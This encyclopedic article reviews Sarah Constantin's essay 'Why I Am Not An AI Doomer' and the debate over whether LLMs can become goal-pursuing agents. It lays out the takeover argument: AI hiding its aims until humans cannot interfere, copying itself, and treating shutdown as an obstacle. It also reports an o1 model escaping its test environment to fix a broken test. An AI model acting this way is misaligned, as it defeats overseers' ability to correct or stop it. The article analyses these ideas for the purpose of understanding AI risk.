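# Sarah Constantin's "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer": the argument, the replies and how it has held up

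## The 2023 essay and the takeover argument it answered

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who has worked in machine learning, published the essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" in April 2023 on the Substack newsletter Rough Diamonds. Constantin argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were not on course to become agents able to take over the world. "AI doomer" is a loose label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity, and many people given the label dislike it. Constantin agreed with them about more than the title suggests, but disagreed about whether bigger and better versions of the 2023 systems would become the thing they feared.

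In *Rethinking AI*, a 2024 follow-up that withdrew much of the original case, Constantin described the core of that case as "basic skepticism" that current models were on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even the kind of intelligence that keeps an animal alive. Animal intelligence is an unusual standard here. A mouse can't write a school essay, but it will look for another route to food if its usual one is blocked. Constantin doubted that LLMs were getting closer to that ability.

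Constantin had worked mostly in applied machine learning. The author note on Newsletterly's directory page, *Sarah Constantin*, lists a mathematics PhD, data science at Palantir, machine learning for drug discovery and a job at Nanotronics, which built AI-controlled factories. Constantin's doubt dated back to at least 2017, when the post "Strong AI Isn't Here Yet" was published. Years later, sceptics were still recommending it as the best argument that existing methods would not scale up to strong AI.

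### How engineers train a language model

Engineers build an LLM in stages. In the first, pre-training, they start from an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then looks up the token that really did come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

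loss = −log p(next token, given all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text runs "the kettle has boiled, would you like some" and the next word is "tea". The loss (using natural logarithms) is about 0.1 if the network gave "tea" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave "tea" only 0.1. The program nudges the network's billions of internal numbers in whatever direction would have made the loss a little smaller, then repeats this across the rest of the text. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand; the network picks them up through these adjustments because they lower the loss.

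The formula contains a forecast and a piece of text that someone had already written, but no term for any effect the network might have on the world.

In later stages, developers train the network on examples of requests with good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of its answers, and developers adjust the network towards the kind raters prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, does reward the network for the effect of its output. But in the chatbots of early 2023, that effect was usually a rater's approval of a single reply, which is very different from success at a job lasting days.

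### Spring 2023

Until the spring of 2023, the danger AI might pose to humanity was discussed only in a few research groups and internet forums. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely identified with the doomer position, replied in *Time* that six months was far too short. By mid-April the *Financial Times* had run an essay headlined "We must slow the race to God-like AI". In an American poll that month on threats to humanity, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI, compared with 39% about an asteroid strike and 62% about climate change.

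People who took the danger seriously disagreed about its size. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander collected estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend), gave 10 to 20%. The average alignment researcher gave about 30%, and Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%. So "doomer" covered a wide range of views, and someone could reject the label while putting the risk above one in six.

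GPT-4 also raised the question of agency in practice. In April programmers were using it with AutoGPT, free software that runs the model in a loop, so that it writes a plan, carries out a step, stores notes and repeats. AutoGPT had collected about 74,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, overtaking PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, found that it could do some simple, well-defined tasks but was unreliable most of the time on harder ones. Fan put much of the blame on GPT-4 itself and doubted that more sophisticated software around it would help. Anyone who tried AutoGPT that month would have found its performance consistent with Constantin's essay.

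### The takeover argument in four steps

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's many essays make the takeover argument at length, but its core is short.

1. AI surpasses humans. Someone builds a system that is better than people at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. The human brain is unlikely to be the ceiling, since evolution never selected anyone for skill at astrophysics and people manage it anyway. Constantin granted that this could happen, and wrote that the necessary advance was "of course not impossible". What the essay denies is that the mainstream methods of 2023 were leading there soon.

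2. It pursues goals. The system chooses actions for their expected consequences and persists when circumstances change. This is the step Constantin denied for LLMs and their foreseeable successors, and most of the essay is about it.

3. Its goals conflict with ours. Developers can reward good behaviour in the situations they think to test, and what the system ends up pursuing may come apart from what they wanted everywhere else. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after someone has switched you off. Readers took Constantin to grant this step, at least to the extent of accepting that alignment is hard and that a superhuman agent would be dangerous.

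4. We cannot correct it in time. A system that foresees interference has a reason to hide its aims until interference no longer works, and it may think and copy itself much faster than any human institution can react. Constantin's readers saw no resistance here either.

One of those readers was dismayed that Constantin had conceded alignment, which the reader considered the point most worth contesting, in order to argue about dates. Constantin's timeline was long by the standards of that spring. *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, the post that brought the essay to LessWrong, a forum with many contributors who worry about AI, put Constantin's expected wait for "agentic AGI" at more than ten years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do, and "agentic" limits the forecast to AGI that acts as an agent.

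If the last two steps are granted, the risk of takeover depends heavily on the second. For illustration, someone might think that steps 3 and 4 each have an 80% chance of holding once the steps before them do. They would then put the risk of takeover at 64% of the chance that a superhuman agent appears at all. If the chance of such an agent within ten years is 5%, the risk over that period is about 3%. If it is 50%, the risk is 32%. Two people who agree completely about alignment could therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold, purely because they disagree about what prediction machines can become.

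Constantin seems to have expected progress to continue. In a separate piece that spring, Constantin worked through the supply of computing power and good training data for the coming decade and forecast growth of several orders of magnitude. Constantin claimed that even much bigger models of this kind would still lack something.

### Predicting and pursuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example that illustrates the distinction the essay depends on. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the basket has margarine where a list has "butter". The detective would correct this mistake by changing the word on his list, while the shopper would have to go back for butter because his mistake is in the basket.

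A predictor is like the detective. When its output doesn't match the world, the output has to change, and pre-training repeats that correction an enormous number of times. Someone with a goal is like the shopper and has to change the world, which takes more than a list. If the shop has run out of butter, the shopper needs some idea of where else he might find it, what will happen if he goes there, and whether he still wants it enough to go. Constantin wrote that agency "requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions", and concluded that nobody yet knew how to build "machines that can pursue goals coherently and persistently".

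It is hard to tell from a language model's output whether the model has goals, because human writing is full of plans and instructions by people who do. A very good predictor of such text will produce very good plans, and a plan reads the same whether or not the system that produced it cares about the outcome. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, had addressed this distinction a few months before Constantin's essay in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Andreas also distinguished "a predictive model of text" from an agent that has beliefs and acts on goals, but less sharply than Constantin would. On Andreas's account, language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, and in those contexts they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as the planning software that works out a robot's movements. Andreas added that this does not make them human-like in general.

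In the takeover argument, a machine has goals if it steers towards an outcome and keeps steering when something gets in the way. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues by analogy with human evolution. Prehistoric people who persistently pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who sat idle, so natural selection filled the human mind with wants. Selecting machines for success should have a similar result, and the machines would no more need a human-like feeling of determination than IBM's Deep Blue needed human feelings to play chess. Constantin's essay would therefore not have answered this argument if it had claimed only that LLMs don't want things the way people do.

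Constantin's argument is different from a simpler sceptical one that doesn't work, which is that since engineers trained a language model to predict the next word, that is all it does. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a later post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answers this by again using evolution as a comparison. Evolution shaped people entirely through survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. You can't tell what goes on inside a mind from the pressure that built it. That seems right, and it means a sceptic has to name something that agency requires and explain why training on prediction would fail to produce it, as Constantin tried to do.

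In the essay's most quoted passage, Constantin appealed to the reader's own experience of trying to fix something. At first you blunder about "on autopilot", using the standard tricks that have worked before, and get nowhere. Then you stop, look at the object differently and realize that one part sits behind another, so the front has to come off first. Constantin described this as a switch from brute-force trial and error to something "qualitatively different".

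Constantin uses the passage to argue that human thinking has two modes, and that a machine could get extremely good at the first without having any of the second. She had been working on the idea since 2019, when OpenAI's much weaker GPT-2 model came out. Her post from that year, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, describes how well GPT-2's fake news stories and press releases read if you only skim for style and evocative words. The title is also a joke about people, since a skimming human is on autopilot too.

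The repair story is only suggestive evidence. Most people will recognise how the switch feels, but what feels like a difference in kind could still come from more of the same machinery, or from machinery that training finds by itself once a network is large enough. The story is more useful as a description of what an agent needs. The person with the screwdriver has a picture of how the parts fit together, can tell what will happen if the front comes off, and still wants the same repair after coming to see the object in a new way. These abilities roughly match the three things Constantin thought an agent must have and a text predictor would not get: a world model, causal reasoning, and goals that survive a change in the concepts used to describe the world.

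## Whether prediction can supply what agency needs

### World models

A language model might write well about kettles because it represents water, heat and thirst, or because it has learned which words tend to appear near "kettle". The two kinds of knowledge give much the same predictions on familiar text, but they can give different ones about a situation nobody has written about. Constantin doubted that a network would gain the first kind by learning word associations. An agent needs that kind because the quality of its plans depends on how well it understands what will happen.

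One LessWrong reader accepted that a general AI would need a world model but doubted that anyone could tell whether it had one. The reader argued that a network is an enormous array of numbers, and that no group of them would look like a world model, any more than a group of neurons looks like consciousness. If so, Constantin's distinction could be real but useless as a warning, since a system might acquire a world model without anyone noticing.

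Researchers had already got further than this with small networks. They trained one on only lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that a simple formula applied to its internal activity gave the state of each square, as "my piece" or "their piece". When they edited that activity to describe a different position, the network's choice of moves changed to match. But they knew what to look for, because everyone agrees on what a correct description of an Othello board is, and there is no such description of everything in a newspaper.

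Another approach is to test how a network uses a little new information, without examining its internals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based such a test on the history of astronomy. Kepler could forecast a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton found the force that produces that shape, and could then answer questions that had nothing to do with forecasting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a predictor would be more like Kepler or Newton.

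They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict each planet's next position. It became almost perfect at this, even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further, on a small sample of correct answers, to give the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had found its way to Newton's law should have managed this easily, because the force follows from the two masses and the distance between them:

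F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's answers were poor. When the researchers ran a program to search for the formula that best fit them, it found a different law for each sample of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its answers recovered Newton's law every time.

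Their Othello networks show more clearly what had gone wrong. The networks almost always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. It had kept only the information about the position that it needed for the next move. That is close to what Constantin feared, but practice at predicting moves did teach the networks something. It raised one transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when the task was to judge which colour had more pieces.

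Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on three LLMs from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values measured, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law on request, but they couldn't see that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems per model, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones.

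The orbit result also depended on how the researchers had set up the problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never fully did. Without accurate distances, it could not find a law about distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. The network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its memory to the last few positions, so that it could no longer trace the whole curve, it developed an internal representation of the forces.

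So a network trained only to predict can learn the deeper model without anyone writing the law of gravity into it. But this network learned it because people who already knew the answer had limited its memory to rule out the easier solution. LLM developers mostly do the opposite and give their models as long a memory as they can.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, started from the other end. They assumed a capable agent and asked what must be inside it. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can see and any of which it can reach from any other, and the odds of each action's results never change. It receives goals that are chains of up to n steps, such as "get to the pantry, then to the stove". On every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls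 short. They proved that someone who can only watch the agent's choices can work out P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The agent's goal is for the door to open either at most k times in n tries or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so you can repeat the offer with different values of k and see where its choice flips. If it flips at around 30 in 100, the door opens about 30% of the time, and you can learn this from the agent's behaviour even if nobody can find it in the network. Longer plans require a more accurate model. For an action with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to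 be at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

Real agents fail completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents that fail this way, in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. They still recovered a fairly accurate model, provided the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and agents that choose partly at random.

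The theorem supports half of Constantin's argument, that agency needs a world model, but it doesn't show whether predictors have one. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with what happens immediately after its first action need not contain any model of its world, so success at one-step goals doesn't guarantee that a system has one. But if a system built on an LLM reliably achieves many different goals that take many steps, it has a model of the environment in which it does so, however it acquired that model. Whether LLMs can do this has to be settled by looking at their performance rather than their training formula.

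### Causal reasoning

Someone who acts needs to know what their action will change, and this can differ from what usually goes with it. Take a barometer whose needle reads low exactly when the air pressure is low, which is 30% of the time. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and other pressure with probability 0.1. If you look at the needle and it is low, you should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Now suppose you open the case and push the needle down with your finger. You haven't touched the weather, so the chance of a storm is the same as on any other day:

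P(storm | needle low) = 0.8

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting something by hand rather than finding it that way.

A hundred days of records would include about 24 days with a low barometer needle and a storm, 6 with a low needle and no storm, 7 with a storm only and 63 with neither. These numbers fit the true explanation, that pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, but they fit equally well the false explanation that the needle causes storms. Both explanations give the same forecast every day, so a network trained on the records would get the same loss from either, and the loss would not favor the true one. An agent that believed the false one would try to prevent storms by holding the needle up. Adding the pressure to the records wouldn't help, because the needle always matches the pressure.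 Including a single barometer with a stuck needle would help, because its needle would not change with the pressure.

For Constantin, this was a reason to doubt that training on text could produce an agent. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell made the general point more strongly in *Intelligence requires agency* (2023), an excerpt from his book *Free Agents*. He argued that the only way to be sure that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. That is too strong. If A and B each tend to occur with C but not with each other, and no other factor is involved, observation alone can show that C doesn't cause both. But Mitchell is right about the many cases that are like the barometer.

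Readers of Constantin's essay had two replies. One was that a machine can easily practice intervening in video games, where every move is an experiment and a failed one does no harm. AI systems had already learned multiplayer games this way. But they learn about the game, and it takes a further argument to show that this would teach them about real objects such as barometers.

The other reply was that people are also bad at judging what causes what. A baseball player who has a good day in odd socks, for example, may wear odd socks from then on. Another reader answered with the example of a cat batting at a toy that usually makes a noise when hit. The noise is more closely correlated with a hit than the swipe is, since many swipes miss, yet it's obvious to us that the noise didn't cause the hit. We go wrong when the supposed cause and its effect are far apart, or when the effect is partly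 luck. Most of us are very good at judging causes when we can push and pull the things involved, and that is the kind of causal sense an animal needs to get food.

A third answer, which seems stronger than either, is that human writing is full of interventions, unlike the barometer records. People write that they replaced the fuse and the lamp still didn't work, or that they gave half the patients a sugar pill. A network that has to predict the end of "he forced the needle down with his thumb, and outside" does better if it treats a forced needle differently from one that fell by itself. The network is still only predicting text, but the text includes the results of other people's experiments. Constantin doubted in 2024 that papers, manuals and diagrams hold enough of this information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. That doubt is reasonable for new machinery, but much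 weaker for the many causes and effects that people have already tested and described.

Tests of causal reasoning in LLMs measure several different skills, so their results are easy to misread. The worst results come from Corr2Cause, a 2024 test that states which variables are correlated and asks which causal claims follow. It tests pure deduction, because the variables have names like A, B and C and general knowledge doesn't help. Seventeen LLMs did little better than chance. Further training on such problems produced high scores, but these fell sharply when the testers renamed the variables. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the test from 7 variables to 24 and reports that performance degrades in the pattern its mathematical analysis predicts. It proposes letting the system intervene, a remedy Constantin would be unlikely to object to.

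A person without training in statistics would also struggle with 24 abstract variables, but would still know not to push the needle. *METER* (2026) is closer to everyday reasoning. It has 4,145 short texts, each with one question about what caused what, one about what would change if something new happened, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. In a text about a blocked artery, for example, the model has to work out that a procedure to clear the blockage will restore blood flow. Because the text supplies the causal links, *METER* tests whether a model can use causal knowledge, but gives little evidence of whether it could have discovered any. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests both by evaluating how LLM agents gather causal evidence and then act on it. This is the right kind of test for Constantin's claim, which was about agents.

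How much causal knowledge an agent needs also depends on how much its world changes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent in a fixed world can plan well without knowing which of two simultaneous features drives the other. It still needs to know what its own actions lead to, which is already a good deal of causal knowledge. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned the causes as well. For example, an agent that has only encountered working barometers can manage without knowing why they work, but it would need to know that to cope with a broken one.

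### Goals that survive a change of concepts

Constantin's third requirement was that an agent should keep its goal even when the way it understands that goal changes. The essay's example was a chess engine. An engine trained on one format for recording the board generally can't apply its training when the same game is presented in another, so its goal seems tied to the format. A human player who learned from diagrams can pick up written notation in an afternoon, and still wants to checkmate the opponent just as much.

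One reader replied that this is easy to fix by connecting the chess engine to a network that recognises images, so that the pair can play from photographs of a board. Engineers had already coupled language models to image models so that people could ask for a picture in words. Another reader objected that such a pair is two systems with some code between them, and that the chess engine understands photographs no better than before. A defender of coupling can answer that no single part of a brain understands chess either.

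I think the objection survives, but for a different reason.

The programmer who connects the two networks already knows both formats and can specify which patch of the photograph is the white queen. An agent that replaces its own model of the world with a better one has nobody to match the old model to the new one for it, and the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to the queen.

People worried about AI knew about that problem long before Constantin used it as a reason for doubt. De Blanc (2011) wrote about it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. An ontology is the set of objects and concepts a system uses to describe the world. In de Blanc's example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which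 it understands in terms of how atoms move. Then it learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal now refers to things that its best theory may not include, and it can't plan until it decides what the goal means.

You could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensors, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected that because we want the agent to change the world, and a sensor reading is only a stand-in for that change. For example, an agent that wants a thermometer to show 20 degrees can put it in a cup of warm water instead of heating the room.

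De Blanc proposed a translation instead. If U gives the value of each state in the old ontology, the agent looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and values a new state x at U(φ(x)). Translating a new state into the old terms, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly the same result as predicting directly in the new ontology.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search found a map that matches the ends with the ends and splits the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as it should. But that goal refers to a place the agent can recognize, since it can see when it has reached an end. If it had wanted to stand in the second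 square from the left, the same map would give that square a value of 1 and the middle square 0.503, so reaching a place its programmer never considered would count as about half a success. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it becomes unworkable for large ontologies.

Constantin's argument requires that an agent become ineffective when the translation goes badly. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, allows for both a harmless outcome, in which the AI can no longer make sense of the world, and a catastrophic one, in which it goes on acting on its old preferences. An agent that is supposed to maximise pleasure over time, for example, might learn from relativity that time passes differently for people in motion, and then forbid happy people to move or send them off at close to the speed of light. It would be pursuing a garbled goal as skilfully as before, which is one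 of the things doomers fear.

Recent experiments bear on part of this. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to imitate a strong chess engine and then tested it on positions unlike any in its training. With extra pieces on the board, such as a third white queen, 97% of its moves were still legal, but its agreement with the engine's best move fell from 56% to 30%. This shows that the rules it had learned carried over to strange positions better than its strategy did. The experiments don't test Constantin's example, because the board notation stayed the same.

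A chemistry experiment that Vafa and colleagues cite comes closer. Yan, Chen and Cho found in 2025 that LLMs make inconsistent predictions about a molecule when it is written in different ways. The drop in performance on Corr2Cause when variable names are changed looks like the same weakness. In both cases knowledge failed to carry over, but neither experiment gave the system a goal to keep. To test the whole claim, researchers would have to give an agent a goal stated in terms that turn out to be mistaken, let it discover the mistake, and see what it pursues afterwards.

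An LLM would have an advantage in such a test that de Blanc's agent lacked. Physicists still cared about the temperature of their offices after they learned quantum mechanics, and their textbooks explain at length how temperature fits into the new theory. A model trained on those books can use their translation between the old concept and the new theory. It would have no such translation to draw on if its concepts went beyond everything people have written, and even a model that could state the right translation might not act on it.

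## Whether a capable predictor becomes an agent, and whether delay means safety

Even if an agent needs a world model, causal reasoning and durable goals, developers may not have to build them in deliberately. One of Constantin's readers on LessWrong argued that a future AI could begin with no goals and still become dangerous as soon as someone gave it a prompt that required goal-directed behaviour. The reader thought the AI would have to act as an agent to carry out the prompt, and that it was nearly impossible to write a goal such an agent could pursue without destroying humanity.

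### Latent agency

The reader cited two pieces by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning. One is a 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, in which an AI that has read a great deal about Clippy, an imaginary paperclip-making AI, begins to reason as though it were Clippy and takes over the world.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* traces the idea of "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in 2012 that AGI would by default answer questions and leave the acting to people. Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. An agent can choose which data to look at and which experiment to run next, so it learns faster than a system that waits for questions, and its owner doesn't have to pay someone to approve every step.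 *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) adds that people often can't specify in advance all the sub-goals a job will need, so they would rather give the system the end goal and let it choose the sub-goals itself, which makes it both useful and risky.

This explains why developers would want agents, but it doesn't show that a prompt can turn a predictor into one. Another LessWrong reader objected that carrying out a prompt well may require agency, but if Constantin was right that the models of 2023 had none, they would just do it badly. The reader who had cited Gwern answered that the ability might already be there, unused, until the right prompt brought it out. ChatGPT behaved a little like an agent when people asked it to plan. The reader accepted that it probably wasn't one, but expected later models to be.

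Language models can have abilities that their users have not yet found. Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised one model's score from 18% to 79%. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the sums. But someone who believes that models have latent agency can explain any failure by saying that nobody has found the right prompt, so AutoGPT's poor results in April 2023 could not refute the idea, though they could not support it either.

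The idea needs a reason to expect prediction to produce such an ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, offered one that same month in *On AutoGPT*, replying directly to Constantin, whose essay he called excellent. He argued that a network predicts text better if it can simulate the people and causes that produced the text. In another post, which the blog Deep Dish later quoted, he wrote that "the world is full of goal-seeking beings". Suppose an engineer's log reads "Restarted the server, still down. Checked the cable, fine. Next I". To predict the rest, a network has to work out what someone who wants the server running would try next.

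Others have made the same argument, both before and since. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, held that a network whose loss kept falling would eventually have to learn every pattern in language, including goal-directed optimisation. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models can pick up goal-directedness by imitating people who express goals. None of this implies that the network has a goal between prompts. Mowshowitz didn't know whether a model would begin to pursue its own ends during training, and wrote that he could believe a wide variety of answers.

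He was more confident about Constantin's particular requirements. He couldn't see how a working world model could leave out causality, so he expected causal understanding to develop as world models improved, without anyone aiming for it. He conceded that AutoGPT lacked goals that survive a change of concepts, and that this might be a fatal weakness. But he thought software wrapped around the model could supply such goals, to the degree that humans have them, once "the whole internet" had tinkered with the problem for years.

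That forecast was about half right. Today's agents run inside such software, which stores notes, calls other programs and returns the results to the model. But developers also changed the models. They now use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check whether the finished work succeeds, and reward the model when it does. Constantin's doubt was strongest for a network trained only to predict, and the leading models now get other training too.

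### Something at stake

The Deep Dish blogger credited Constantin's essay with starting their interest in agency, and in 2025 defended a version of its conclusion on different grounds. By then the blogger believed that LLMs had learned causality and world models from text, which abandons much of Constantin's case. The blogger then asked why agency shouldn't emerge from prediction too, and answered that an agent must have something to lose.

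The argument draws on a theory called active inference, which treats a living thing as a predictor that can either revise its predictions or act to make them true. Your body in effect predicts that your blood pressure will stay within a certain range. If the pressure rises too high, the body keeps the prediction and relaxes the blood vessels until the pressure falls back into range. Even an amoeba does something like this when it moves towards food, since without food it will eventually fall apart. An LLM has no blood pressure or hunger to regulate, and a wrong answer doesn't threaten its existence. Deep Dish concludes that an LLM can imitate an agent but can never have wants of its own.

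The researcher Jan Kulveit had described the gap as much smaller a year earlier, when he compared LLMs with active inference in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. An LLM does affect the world, since people post its text and act on its advice. The main thing missing is a fast way for the results of its actions to change what it learns. Kulveit wanted to know what would happen as that feedback loop became faster. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* goes further, interpreting a model's outputs, together with what the surrounding software does with them, as actions that already complete the loop. If either account is right, the difference between an LLM and an amoeba is partly an engineering problem that engineers are working on.

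Several of the hundreds of people who responded to the essay said that an agent would try to survive even without a survival instinct, because survival helps with almost any goal. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* accepted that reasoning for agents but denied that LLMs would become agents. It held that an agent needs at least a standing reward signal, persistent memory, and a way to change the world to suit its aims. It also conceded that the link between agency and active inference was "more like a strong hunch than anything else".

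Agent software already provides the memory and the means of acting. Most systems still lack a standing reward once training ends, but it is doubtful that steering towards an outcome requires one. A chess engine can beat the best human players with nothing at stake. Nor does having a goal to maintain make a system dangerous, since a thermostat maintains a set temperature and is harmless. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from the same month as Constantin's, argues that any plan powerful enough to push the world into a very hard-to-reach state is likely to be dangerous, regardless of what the system that produced it feels or has at stake.

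### Wanting as behaviour

Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, has argued that for hard problems, a written plan doesn't avoid the need for an agent, even though people can read the plan before they carry it out. In his view, the world is too large and surprising for anyone to write the whole plan in advance, so something has to keep revising it as results come in.

In November 2023 Soares built this into an argument about wanting. He was answering people who thought LLMs had turned out not to want much and who asked when the pessimists would admit it. He was not answering Constantin. He used wanting "in the behaviorist sense" to mean steering towards an outcome in spite of obstacles, which is close to what having a goal means in the takeover argument. Nobody would say a blender wants apples because it whirs, but people would start to talk about its goals if it spat out an orange, crawled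 to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks are full of obstacles, so Soares expected a system that succeeds at them to behave as if it wants things. He called the connection almost tautological. He also argued that the system's target need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one a user asked for. Similarly, humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants but invented contraception. If a machine that is very good at removing obstacles has the wrong target, it would treat people trying to shut it down as an obstacle too.

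Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, objected that the argument switched between two meanings of "want". If a system wants X only in the sense that it finds good strategies for X when asked and adapts them to setbacks, you can change what it wants by asking for something else. The takeover argument needs a system whose aims you can't redirect, and success at long tasks doesn't establish that. Another commenter thought it mattered whether you consider the model alone or the program that runs it. A language model that only answers "what should be done next?" may have no aims, but a program that asks it that question ten thousand times and acts on each answer may steer toward a goal as persistently as Soares's blender.

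A system can also pursue a goal past some obstacles but not others. A chess engine will find a way to win against almost any moves, but if you tip over the board it does nothing, because its "wanting" extends only to the game. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues that makes this measurable. They define a decision as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that you can predict the decision by assuming it aims at that outcome. By that measure, a chess engine is highly goal-directed towards checkmate and not at all towards keeping the board upright.

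Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in 2025, again without addressing Constantin. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to their book, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. o1 dealt with an obstacle outside the "board", but it did so to finish the task it had been set, so the example supports the first of Soares's claims and not the second.

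### How long agents keep going

The link between persistence and reliability is easy to calculate. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the whole:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it about 90% of the time. This was an ordinary explanation for AutoGPT's failures in 2023, since a model that writes excellent single replies can still be nearly useless over a long job.

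An agent can reach 99.9% reliability per step by making fewer mistakes or by fixing the ones it makes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective reliability is 99.9%. Fixing mistakes is closer to what Constantin meant by agency, because the agent has to compare what happened with what it was trying to do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has turned persistence into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then set AI agents the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that amounts to

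P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls off. The number h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The minutes measure the difficulty of the task for a person. The model may finish much sooner.

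The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of that year, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which meant growth had outpaced the old trend. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If Constantin had been right that such models could not pursue a goal coherently and persistently, horizons should have levelled off near the length of a single good reply.

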